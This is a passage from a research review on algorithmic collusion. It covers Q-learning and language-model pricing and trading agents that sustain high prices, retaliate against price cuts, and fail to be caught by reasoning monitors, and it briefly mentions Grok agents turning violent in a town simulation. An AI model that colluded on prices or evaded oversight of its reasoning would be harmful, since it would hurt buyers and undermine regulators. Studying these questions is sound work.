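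When demand is constant, the price reveals the rival's output, and programs that saw only the price did better than those that saw both outputs. One likely reason is that their table had 555 cells instead of 3,375, so they explored each cell more often. After allowing for this difference, noisy monitoring lowered performance by about 9 percentage points with two demand levels and about 18 with five.

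In Green and Porter's model, firms fight price wars for a fixed number of periods. A program that stores only the last price cannot count periods, and if it punished whenever the price was low, the punishment would keep the price low and never end. The Q-learners instead learned to produce more the lower the price was. After a shock, they raised output sharply, then cut it gradually as the price recovered, until they were colluding again. As in Green and Porter's model, both weak demand and cheating set off these price wars. With five demand levels, the programs hardly reacted to price changes unless the price was already fairly low.

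### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, challenged the idea that punishment keeps these prices high. They rebuilt the 2020 market, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, and then froze their Q-tables to stop further learning. The trained pairs averaged 0.67 on a collusion index that is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price.

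The original test reproduced the original result. After one agent was forced to undercut its rival, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006 pairs. The undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best possible strategy against each frozen partner, which they could do because the partner's response in each of the 225 states was fixed and known. Switching to that strategy would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by as much as 94%. Both agents were already doing the best they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

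Retaliation can make undercutting unprofitable for an agent that then follows its learned strategy, but profitable for one that chooses its best reply during the price war. Suppose colluding earns an agent 10 per period and undercutting earns it 14. The rival responds with one period of low prices, then returns to its high price whatever the cheater does in the meantime. If the cheater follows its learned strategy during the price war, it earns 4, for a two-period total of 18, less than the 20 from colluding. If it chooses the best reply to the low price, it earns 7, for a total of 21, and can then undercut again.

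Other tests looked at what sets off the response:

- *Price rises.* When one program had to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this in the same market.
- *Arbitrary starting points.* In 914 pairs, the prices ended up in the same place from all 225 possible starting points, so they would have returned after any disturbance. Tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took about 14 periods instead of 5.
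- *A rival that punishes for ever.* Against a program playing grim trigger that began by cooperating, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77%) undercut within four periods and lost its cooperation permanently.
- *New partners.* When agents from different training runs met, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when the two had learned the same price with their old partners.

The tables were large enough to hold a real punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote by hand grim trigger and a more forgiving rule into tables of the same size, and both rules worked as intended.

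Some of these tests are more damaging than others. A penal code can punish any departure from the agreed path, including a price rise, and Green and Porter's firms punish even when nobody has cheated. The grim-trigger result mostly shows that what the agents learned does not carry over to unfamiliar rivals. A frozen program cannot learn from being punished, and it had probably never faced such an opponent in training. The 17.5% gain is the most serious finding because it concerns the partner that each agent trained with.

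### One undercut or a whole plan

Calvano and colleagues had already noticed some of these facts but interpreted them differently. In 92% of their sessions, prices also returned to the long-run level from every starting point. They took this to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation, which a pair must be able to do if random exploration keeps disrupting it. They also matched programs with new partners and called the coordination "almost completely pair-specific". The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but they left learning on, and the gain recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the same team argued in a later paper that the learned collusion is genuine, citing the response to forced price cuts and the fact that collusion depends on patience.

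Researchers disagree most sharply about whether a clever rival could exploit these programs. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions neither program could do better along the path of play, and that the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2%. They concluded that a rival would have very little scope to exploit a trained program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation considered only a single departure, after which the deviating program returns to its learned strategy. Their calculation allows the deviator to replace its whole strategy. If they have read the earlier method correctly, both sets of numbers can be right.

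The audited pairs also trained differently, for a fixed two million steps with regular restarts instead of until their strategies were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell but was still 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to give a precise figure.

The trained programs punish a simple undercut by responding in a way that makes it unprofitable. This does not enforce the high prices, because a better deviation would still be profitable. The high prices last because the programs stop exploring before they find that deviation. A firm that could study a rival's program and compute the best reply might therefore break the collusion, although a rival that was still learning could respond differently from one that had stopped. The audit also covers only one market and one simple type of learner. With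 finer price grids and the same amount of training, the collusion index fell to 0.23, so the outcome depends heavily on how thoroughly the programs can explore.

### High prices without threats

Other learning failures can also keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reports that Abada and Lambin found high prices among programs that explored too little, even though they had too little memory to make a threat. Hansen and colleagues studied identical programs with no randomness, which always try the same price at the same time, so neither finds out what happens when it undercuts the other.

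Banchio and Mantegazza described a subtler process in which the two programs' errors become correlated. It can happen when a program updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken. Suppose A and B have no memory and have been cooperating. A tries defection, gets a higher payoff and keeps defecting. B's payoff falls, and it defects too. Both now get 0, so their estimates for defection fall, while their estimates for cooperation still partly reflect what they got when both cooperated. Both may then switch back at about the same time. Their cooperation is in effect linked, although neither can respond to what the other did. Asker and colleagues found that prices fall to the competitive level if short-sighted programs also update their estimates for the prices they didn't charge.

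In all these cases, at least one program is making a mistake that better software might correct. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that high prices can also arise without such mistakes. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit collusion, but learning algorithms can keep prices high without it. A regulator might instead consider banning programs that contain threats.

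In the simplest version of the model, two sellers, A and B, have zero costs. A buyer wants one unit, will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. Competition should push the price close to zero. A first adopts a *no-regret* algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the prices B charged. B then chooses a pricing method that does well against A's algorithm.

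B can do well without reacting to A. Each period, B can draw its price at random, with a 0.37/p chance that the price is at least p, for any p between 0.37 and 1. If A charges slightly less than p, it sells with probability 0.37/p, so it earns about 0.37 on average whatever p is. B can adjust these probabilities slightly so that A earns most by charging almost 1, which A's algorithm will learn to do. B then undercuts A 63% of the time and also earns about 0.37 on average. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, although neither seller has a rule for retaliation.

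Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if seller A uses any no-regret algorithm and seller B does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue. The proven fraction is small, but their numerical work suggests prices of at least 0.74 of the monopoly level. With a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, the two sellers' choices can also form a Nash equilibrium, so neither would gain by changing its method.

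A's learning still restrains B to some extent. If B charged 0.99 in every period, A's algorithm would learn to charge 0.98 and take the whole market. B therefore has a reason not to do this, even though nobody programmed A to punish, which makes a ban on threats hard to define. The result depends on the sellers using different kinds of method. If both use common no-regret algorithms that the paper calls mean-based, the price falls to the competitive level in this simple market.

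### Trading programs and noise

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both punishment and learning errors in one simulated market, and which appears depends partly on the amount of noise. In this market, several speculators who know what an asset is worth trade alongside *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random, and investors who largely ignore information. When the speculators trade heavily, they push the price towards the asset's true value and erode their own profit. They earn more as a group by trading cautiously, but each would gain by trading more than the others.

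Q-learners replaced the speculators. When noise was low and the price reflected information only loosely, they learned price triggers much like Green and Porter's. After a large unexpected price movement, they traded aggressively for a time, which lowered everyone's profit.

When noise was high, or the price followed information closely, the programs did not learn price triggers. Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders could not use such triggers to sustain collusion in those conditions. The speculators need prices informative enough to expose a cheat, but they also need their own trades not to move the price much, and they cannot have both. The programs still earned more than competitive profits, which Dou and colleagues attribute to a learning bias they nickname "artificial stupidity".

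The bias arises because a program stops trying an action after bad luck but keeps trying it after good luck. Suppose cautious trading always earns 1, while aggressive trading earns 3.2 or −0.8 with equal probability, for an average of 1.2. A program with a learning rate of 0.15 starts with the correct estimates and counts only immediate profit. One bad result from aggressive trading lowers that estimate to 0.85 × 1.2 − 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.90. The program then switches to cautious trading and, unless it explores, never gets the results that would correct its estimate. A good result raises the estimate to 1.5, but the program then keeps trading aggressively, and two bad results in a row are enough to make it switch. Since every program gives up aggressive trading for the same reason, they all trade cautiously and profit from it.

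The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Price triggers | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| **More noise** | Less collusion | More collusion |
| **More patient programs** | More collusion | Little change |
| **Main source of the extra profit** | Investors who pay little attention to information | Noise traders |

Given this pattern, the rise in profits with δ in the 2020 pricing experiment is evidence for punishment. It is not conclusive, because Calvano and colleagues point out that changing δ also changes how quickly a Q-learner revises its estimates. In the trading simulations, all the speculators also used the same algorithm and settings. Dou and colleagues say this uniformity helps produce both kinds of collusion but is not essential. A more advanced program could disrupt the kind that comes from learning bias.

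### When programs know more about demand

Regulators could try to weaken collusion by restricting what pricing programs know. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, tested this with two Q-learners selling an identical product. Demand in each period was equally likely to be low or high, and only an intermediary saw which. The programs could see each other's past prices. The intermediary followed one of three policies: it told them nothing about demand, it always reported demand correctly, or it reported high demand correctly but sometimes reported low demand as high.

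For rational firms using grim trigger, how much it is best to know about demand depends on their patience, δ. As in the earlier example of a cartel with home markets, firms that know when demand is high are harder to restrain. In Wang and Ye's example, uninformed firms can earn a joint profit of 16 if δ is at least 0.5. Fully informed firms can earn 17 by matching the price to demand, but only if δ is at least about 0.60, and at δ = 0.5 they earn just 9. Full information should therefore raise profits only if δ is above about 0.59, and less patient firms should do better without any.

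Contrary to the theory, full information raised the Q-learners' profits when δ was low, and no information raised them when δ was high. The same reversal appeared in a second market with differentiated products. Results with the intermediary's partly misleading reports were closer to the theory. With a suitable rate of misreporting, these reports yielded higher profits than full information at every δ.

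Wang and Ye do not fully explain the reversal. Full information makes the table four times as large, which spreads exploration more thinly and may hurt patient programs, but that would not explain why information helps impatient ones. Wang and Ye also did not test whether the programs were punishing one another. They warn that proposed US limits on sharing competitors' data could backfire if patient pricing programs collude better with less information. Because the evidence comes only from simple Q-learners, it justifies testing such a rule first but is too weak to predict that the rule would fail.

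### Inferring defection from results

Another line of work builds conditional punishment into learning agents to promote cooperation. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2017), Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer proposed an early method for agents that cannot see what their partners do. The agent first uses reinforcement learning to learn a cooperative strategy and a selfish one. It then tracks its own average payoff and cooperates while that average is above a cut-off, switching to the selfish strategy whenever it falls below until it recovers.

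In one of Peysakhovich and Lerer's test games, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other's catch. Young fish are worth more if they can cross the lake and mature, so a cooperative agent leaves them for its partner. An agent whose partner takes the young fish finds fewer mature ones on its own side. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared an agent following their rule with agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect. The agent following the rule cooperated with cooperators and limited its losses against defectors. It also gave a partner that was still learning a reason to cooperate.

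The rule's guarantees concern payoffs averaged over a very long game, and noisy payoffs can make it slow to detect defection. In the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, a cooperating A averages 1 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, so its cut-off might be 0. If the noise in each payoff has a standard deviation of 5, A needs about 68 periods to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error each way. Doubling that standard deviation quadruples the number of periods. A defector with δ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to a punishment 68 periods away.

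A history of cooperation also protects an agent that later defects. If B cooperates for 100 periods and then starts to defect, A's average takes about another 100 periods to fall from 1 to 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer found a similar weakness in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring a point hurts the other player more than it helps the scorer. When the harm came as rare but large losses, a rule based only on results did worse than one based on the partner's actions.

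### Learning which actions to punish

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) has agents identify defection from the actions they see others take. Each agent trains a neural network to predict which action by another agent would most reduce its own reward in the current situation. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely. More harmful actions bring larger fines. Imposing a fine also reduces the punisher's own reward, and an agent cannot fine anyone it cannot see.

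In a simple public goods game, five agents each have 1 to contribute, and the game triples the total contribution and divides it equally among them. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor, a fine above 0.1 from each should be enough to make contributing the better choice. In simulations, full cooperation required a fine of 0.2 when punishers lost little by punishing and 0.3 when they lost a lot.

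Tang and colleagues also used four games that take place on a grid:

- In the Coin Game, either of two agents gets 1 for any coin, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other agent 2.
- In the snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gives all four agents 6 and costs the one that clears it 4.
- In the stag hunt, four agents can catch low-value hares alone or work together to catch stags.
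- In the foraging game, which has 12 agents, some can pick forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently lowers the value of everyone else's berries from 3 to 1.

The comparison included independent learners, agents that anticipate how others learn, agents that share rewards, and agents using three other punishment methods. All the learners could punish. The new method matched or beat all of these in every game. The reward-sharing method, D3C, came closest in the Coin Game and the snowdrift game but did worse than independent learners in the foraging game. Two of the other punishment methods gave agents an artificial reward for punishing, which led them to neglect the game. In the Coin Game, agents using one of these methods ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

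To see which parts of the method mattered, Tang and colleagues replaced the trained prediction network with a random one. They also tested a version that punished every defection it detected, instead of punishing less often when punishment didn't seem to work.

| Total reward to the group | Full method | Random predictions | Punishes every detected defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin Game** | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
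| **Snowdrift** | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| **Stag hunt** | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| **Foraging** | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Agents had to identify the harmful actions to get cooperation. Those that punished at random got little or none, because the fines no longer depended on what anyone did.

The agents do not choose whether to punish, because a formula sets the fine. An agent pays its share of the cost, but its threat is credible because it cannot decide to withhold the fine. The formula also makes a fine less likely when earlier fines have failed to reduce defection. This saves money against an opponent that never changes its behaviour and makes almost no difference to the results against opponents that learn. But it also lets an agent escape punishment by ignoring it for long enough. Tang and colleagues tested the method against fixed strategies and ordinary learners, none of them designed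 to exploit this weakness.

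## Do language-model agents punish rivals that cheat?

A Q-learning program may need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn how a rival responds to a price cut. A language model can set prices from the first period, and its training text includes descriptions of price wars. But most experiments record only the prices that agents reach, which makes it hard to tell whether a language model would fight a price war.

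### High prices and talk of price wars

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. Each unit costs 1 to produce, the one-shot equilibrium price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to seek high long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that its competitor was a computer program.

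Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One contained a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other a statement that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the one-shot equilibrium with both, but the profitability prompt led to higher prices than the other prompt and to profits close to the monopoly level. When they repeated the profitability version in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79.

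Fish and colleagues looked for signs of punishment in the agents' prices and written plans. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they rewound the market to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran the period again. The agent's price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Replacing the plan also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

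The evidence from prices is weaker. With the profitability prompt, when one firm's price was 0.10 lower, the other's was about 0.01 lower in the next period. With the other prompt, it was about 0.002 lower. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so these effects faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with reward and punishment. But even a firm that never punishes has a reason to follow a price cut, because its most profitable price falls when its rival charges less. In this market, such a firm would lower its price by roughly 0.03 to 0.04 for every 0.10 its rival cut, so the correlation is not evidence of anything harsher than ordinary competition.

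### Forcing an agent to cheat in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, adapt the forced price cut from the Q-learning experiments. They pause a running market and copy it, including every agent's history and notes. In the copy, they force one agent to cheat for a single period. Both markets then continue with the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's behavior should be due to the cheating.

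Suppose both firms charge 1.81 in the original, and in the copy one firm cheats by charging 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, its response is 1, because it has matched the whole cut. Even when nobody cheated, the copy did not always match the original. Their answers were identical in 94–98% of calls to models on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23–45% of calls to OpenAI's models. This makes the results for OpenAI's models noisier but does not bias them.

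Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it is stronger than the response of a rival that does not punish and if the cheater does not gain from cheating. In the pricing market, they therefore compare each response with a *best-response baseline*, the share of a price cut that a firm would match if it cared only about current profit. This share ranges from 0.29 to 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut.

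They also use placebos, agents that cannot be colluding. One kind trades alone, and another has instructions to care only about the current period. If a placebo behaves like the agent under study, fear of future punishment cannot explain that behavior. One such short-sighted agent, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, followed its rival's past price with a slope of 0.21, twice the largest slope that Fish and colleagues found for GPT-4.

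Another way to check whether agents are playing an equilibrium or favour particular numbers is to multiply all the prices by ten. Agents playing an equilibrium should scale their prices by the same factor. Tran and Yu tried this on seven sets of pricing agents built from open models, and in six of them the agents' prices shifted relative to the competitive and monopoly prices.

### Punishing on noisy evidence

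Tran and Yu's second market is a financial market like the one Dou and colleagues studied, where informed traders gain if they all hold back. In Tran and Yu's version, two traders learn the asset's value anew each period. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the *order flow*, which is the sum of their orders and random orders from other people.

To check that the test could detect punishment, Tran and Yu told traders run by copies of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to each order 0.35 times the asset's value and, after evidence of cheating, to punish by ordering 1.0 times its value. In one version the traders saw each other's orders. In the other they saw only the order flow, and were told to punish when it exceeded the agreed total by more than one standard deviation of the random orders.

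| What the traders saw | Rival's extra order after cheating, per unit of value | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's orders | 0.34 ± 0.16 | No clear gain or loss |
| Only the order flow | 0.06 ± 0.08 | Yes |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals. With visible orders, the agents did punish cheating, but less than they should have, since a trader that followed its instructions exactly could have responded by as much as 0.65. Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, responded by 0.58 with visible orders, and cheating against it lost money.

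When the agents saw only the order flow, their punishment was too small to measure. The rule itself explains much of this. Random orders alone exceed one standard deviation about 16% of the time, so they trigger the rule that often even when both traders comply. The most profitable one-period deviation raises a trader's order from 0.35 to about 0.89 times the asset's value, which increases the chance of triggering the rule to about 25% when the value is moderately high and to 41% when it is very high. Even a trader that followed the rule perfectly would respond by only about 0.11 on average, which is within the margin of error. The weak response is therefore not evidence that the agents were unwilling to punish.

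False alarms also cause more false alarms. Two punishing traders together order 2.0 times the value instead of 0.7, which raises the order flow and makes another alarm likely. On average, the traders together ordered 0.97 times the value. Green and Porter's cartel avoids this problem by ending each price war after a fixed time. A different rule might have worked better, but small deviations would still be hard to detect, because a trader that cheats on the most profitable cartel raises the order flow by only about 0.27 standard deviations per unit of value.

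Small deviations could escape punishment even when orders were visible. Tran and Yu told another group of agents to keep to the most profitable cartel order, 0.53 times the value, and to tolerate small excesses. The most profitable deviation exceeded that order by about the tolerated amount and raised the deviating agent's profit. A much larger deviation provoked a stronger response and lost money.

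Traders that were not told to punish did not do so. In 24 tests with visible orders, none of their responses was significantly above zero. Across all 140 tests, two responses were, about as many as chance would produce. These traders earned no more than the one-shot equilibrium profit, so they had no cartel to protect. Tran and Yu also let some of them exchange one message per period. Most messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened another or responded to a deviation.

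### The one prompted model that retaliated

Tran and Yu tested nine models as pricing agents, without training them or telling them to punish. Only GPT-5.2 punished. Its response to a rival's 10% price cut was 1.01, compared with a baseline of 0.37 for a firm that cared only about current profit. A short-sighted version of GPT-5.2 did not respond this way. Qwen3-32B also exceeded the baseline in one test, but so did its placebo.

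GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Of the other six, one settled above the monopoly price, one had unequal prices, two settled at low prices, and two still had falling prices when they ended after 100 periods. Its average profit was 1.14 times the one-shot equilibrium profit, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the longer sessions that Fish and colleagues ran with the same model, the figure was 1.22, and a full monopoly would have earned 1.51. The two studies therefore differ less in their profit results than in their conclusions.

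The evidence that GPT-5.2 retaliates is stronger than the evidence that its retaliation deters cheating. It was unclear whether rivals gained or lost by cheating against it, partly because its behaviour varied so much.

### What training against different rivals teaches

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices. A model plays eight sessions under the same conditions, and training makes an answer more likely if it leads to higher profits than the average across the eight. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B with a discount factor of 0.9. Before training, this model charged far more than the monopoly price and did not respond to its rival.

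When the model trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge 1.50, close to the one-shot equilibrium price, whatever its rival did. None of the copies cheated systematically, so the model had no chance to learn how to respond to cheating.

Other runs used a tit-for-tat rival, which always charged what the agent had charged in the previous period. Undercutting this rival gains customers for one period, and then the rival matches the cut. In all three runs the agent learned to keep its price high. Tran and Yu then paired the agent with a copy of itself. Both copies charged 2.00, and neither responded when the other cut its price, so cheating was profitable.

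A third rival normally charged the monopoly price but cheated in about half of all periods by undercutting that price by 10–25%. The agent could stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 less than both the cheater's price and the one-shot equilibrium price. A war cost the agent 27% of a period's equilibrium profit. The agent learned to match each cut instead, even though fighting would have earned it about 5% more over a whole session.

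| Trained against | Price when paired with a copy | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut, in periods of equilibrium profit | Runs in which copies enforced high prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 | None (1 run) |
| Tit-for-tat rival | 2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 | 0 of 3 |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 | 4 of 9 |

The prices, responses and gains come from the first run of each kind. The last two pairs charge the same price and earn nearly the same profit, but only the copies that trained against the cheater respond to a price cut. Enforcement was a by-product of this training. The cheater returned to the monopoly price whether or not the agent responded, so matching a cut raised the agent's profit immediately but did not deter the next cut. Matching cuts deters only a rival that stands to lose from it, such as the agent's own copy.

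Even then it deters weakly. A 10% cut gains 0.395 of a period's equilibrium profit. In the next period the rival copies the lower price, while the cheat has copied the rival's old, higher one and loses 0.434. If the two keep swapping prices in this way, the cut is unprofitable only when

0.434δ > 0.395, or δ > 0.91.

Price cuts of up to 5% paid even though the rival matched them, because the pair was charging more than the monopoly price, but cuts of 20% lost money. In two of the nine runs, the copies ended up at prices around cost or lower. Copying can also spread mistakes. In one session, a firm priced at cost for no apparent reason, and the other did the same in the next period.

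No language model learned to use the price war unaided. In each of the nine runs, the agent tried it between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Q-learners, which try every price at random, learned to use it in 49 of 50 runs when they had 30 times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 when they had a similar amount.

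Tran and Yu then replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the agent as if it had chosen the war. In all four runs, the agent learned to fight the cheater. But the copies enforced their usual high price against a 10% cut in only one run. In the other three, they fought mainly in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced the war, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session.

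These counts are too small to support precise rates. Four successes in nine are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 14% and 79%. Among larger Qwen models that trained against the cheater, one of five pairs enforced high prices, compared with two of four for a small Llama model. When prices were multiplied by ten, two of the seven Qwen3-0.6B pairs with high prices lost them, so some of what the agents had learned was tied to particular numbers.

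The models that Tran and Yu trained had at most 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models they prompted included open ones of up to 120 billion parameters and four from OpenAI, but no other developer's leading models. The newest model they audited in the pricing market, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025. They used one main trading prompt, with a few rewordings for some models, and tested GPT-5.2 with only one of the two prompts from the earlier pricing study. Each deviation they forced lasted a single period, so the tests could have missed an agent that punishes only persistent cheating.

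### When one agent has less data

An agent that cannot see its rival's prices should find it harder to threaten punishment. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) begins with a model in which one detected deviation ends collusion for good, much like the earlier example of random, error-free inspections. The less likely a seller is to notice its rival's deviation, the more patient the rival must be to cooperate. So when one seller has better data, that seller is less likely to be punished for deviating.

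Keppo and colleagues then ran ten sessions of the standard pricing market with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The agents charged 22% more than the one-shot equilibrium price when both could see each other's past prices, but only 7% more when just one could. In five sessions with GPT-5-mini, the premium fell from 57% to 42%. In one of the DeepSeek sessions, the agent that couldn't see its rival's past prices held its own price at 1.60. The other first tried to lead prices up, then settled at 1.55 and took the extra customers.

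So the better-informed agent undercut the other, as the model predicts. But Keppo and colleagues measured prices rather than punishment, and other explanations are possible. For example, an agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond when that price rises, whether or not it fears cheating. The experiment also did not include a market in which both agents lacked data, so it cannot separate the effect of unequal information from the effect of having less information.

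Prices were also lower when agents were less patient. When one of the two DeepSeek agents was told to value only current profit, prices were 10% above the one-shot equilibrium, and when both were, prices were at the equilibrium. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, prices hardly changed, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. This instruction was vaguer, since it did not specify how much less a later profit was worth.

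Some of these models respond so strongly to the wording of their instructions that incentives may matter less. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the agents charged about 1.04, barely more than cost and far below the competitive price. This instruction changed prices much more than restricting data did.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so a regulator might hope to detect collusion by reading it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this idea on nine models in two-firm markets and eight of the nine in three-firm markets. They compared the influences on price that an agent described with those that statistical tests found in its pricing. They also compared its stated attitude (competitive, cooperative or neutral) with how it priced relative to its rival.

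| Model | Collusion score, two firms | Collusion score, three firms | Match between described and measured influences, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

A collusion score of 0 corresponds to the one-shot equilibrium profit and a score of 1 to the monopoly profit. A match score of 1 would mean a model's reasoning perfectly described the measured influences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model and Llama-3.1 8B the most destructively competitive, but their reasoning matched their behaviour about equally well. Across all nine models, the two scores had no significant relationship, although nine is a small sample.

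A low match does not necessarily mean the reasoning was misleading. If an agent watches its rival closely but neither price changes, a statistical test cannot detect the rival's influence. This might explain some of Sonnet's low score.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning cannot serve as a safeguard on its own, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that a mismatch between reasoning and behaviour is not a reliable warning of collusion. By their measure, the two Claude models' stated attitudes matched their pricing more closely than any other model's did. When the Claude models wrote of cooperating, they priced cooperatively, so a regulator who read their reasoning could have noticed the cooperation. The measure is crude, however, because it counts a firm as cooperative if it charges more than its rival last did, so two firms that both hold the monopoly price count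 as neutral.

Searching the agents' text for threats would also give mixed results. Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2, which did retaliate, wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, while open models wrote about them in up to 16% of theirs but did not retaliate. The experiment with replaced plans shows that written plans can affect the next price, but this is not enough to predict how an agent would respond to a price cut that has not happened.

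### Will reasoning agents reach an equilibrium anyway?

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that agents can learn to play repeated games well without special training. The proof concerns an agent that forms beliefs about its rival's strategy from past play. The agent picks one of the rival's possible strategies at random, favouring those it thinks more likely, and plays the best reply to it. As it sees more evidence, it predicts its rival more accurately and its replies come closer to the best available. If all the agents behave like this, their play eventually approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

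The proof requires each agent to start with some belief, however weak, in the strategy its rival is using. The main version also assumes that every action is visible. Kang extends the result to agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy results that only they see. Agents that think only one period ahead also converge, but only to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so they cannot be relied on to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments.

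Kang tested these predictions by having copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play one another in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and reports that the results agreed with the theory. In the version that planned ahead, an added procedure made the model sample a strategy for its rival and respond to it. The test therefore doesn't show whether a pricing agent would reason this way without that procedure.

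The audit results match Kang's theorem only in part. GPT-5.5 played the one-shot equilibrium in the trading market, which is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and Qwen3-0.6B came close to it in pricing after training against its own copies. But many prompted traders earned less than the equilibrium profit, and small price cuts remained profitable even among the copies that matched each other's cuts. These results do not contradict the theorem, because it guarantees only eventual convergence and the audited sessions lasted between 60 and 200 periods.

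Agents could also satisfy the theorem without being willing to punish, because it concerns only the play that actually occurs. The two copies that had trained against a tit-for-tat rival charged a high price in every period, as they would in an equilibrium where each was ready to retaliate. Neither was ready to retaliate, but an agent that never cheats will not find this out about its rival. Nash equilibrium also allows threats that nobody would carry out, like the one-off threats between A and B, so agents could converge to an equilibrium in which no threat is credible.

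## Does the prospect of punishment restrain language-model agents?

Most of the language models that Tran and Yu audited did not punish rivals that cheated. These models might still behave better when someone else can punish them. The agents that trained against a tit-for-tat rival learned to keep their prices high, but only through repeated losses. In other experiments, researchers tell untrained models about a punishment, or impose one, and measure how the models respond.

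### Certainty and severity

An agent that weighs expected gains and losses should care only about the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, as in the earlier example of random inspections. A fine of 5 after one violation in five should deter it as well as a fine of 1 after every violation. The rare, heavy fine should deter an agent that dislikes risk more. In research on people, however, the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

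The designer of a punishment also has reason to prefer making it more certain over making it more severe, because a heavy punishment does more harm when it falls on the innocent. If the shared alarm in the earlier example caught 95% of defections instead of 50%, about half the punishment would be enough, and each false alarm would do about half as much harm.

### Certain proof in a simulated town

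Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, varied the certainty of proof but not the punishment. Ten agents, all running the same Grok model, lived for two or three simulated days in a town where they could work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers chose Grok because a society of Grok agents had turned violent and died out in an earlier simulation, Emergence World. They ran four experiments with 79 main runs in total.

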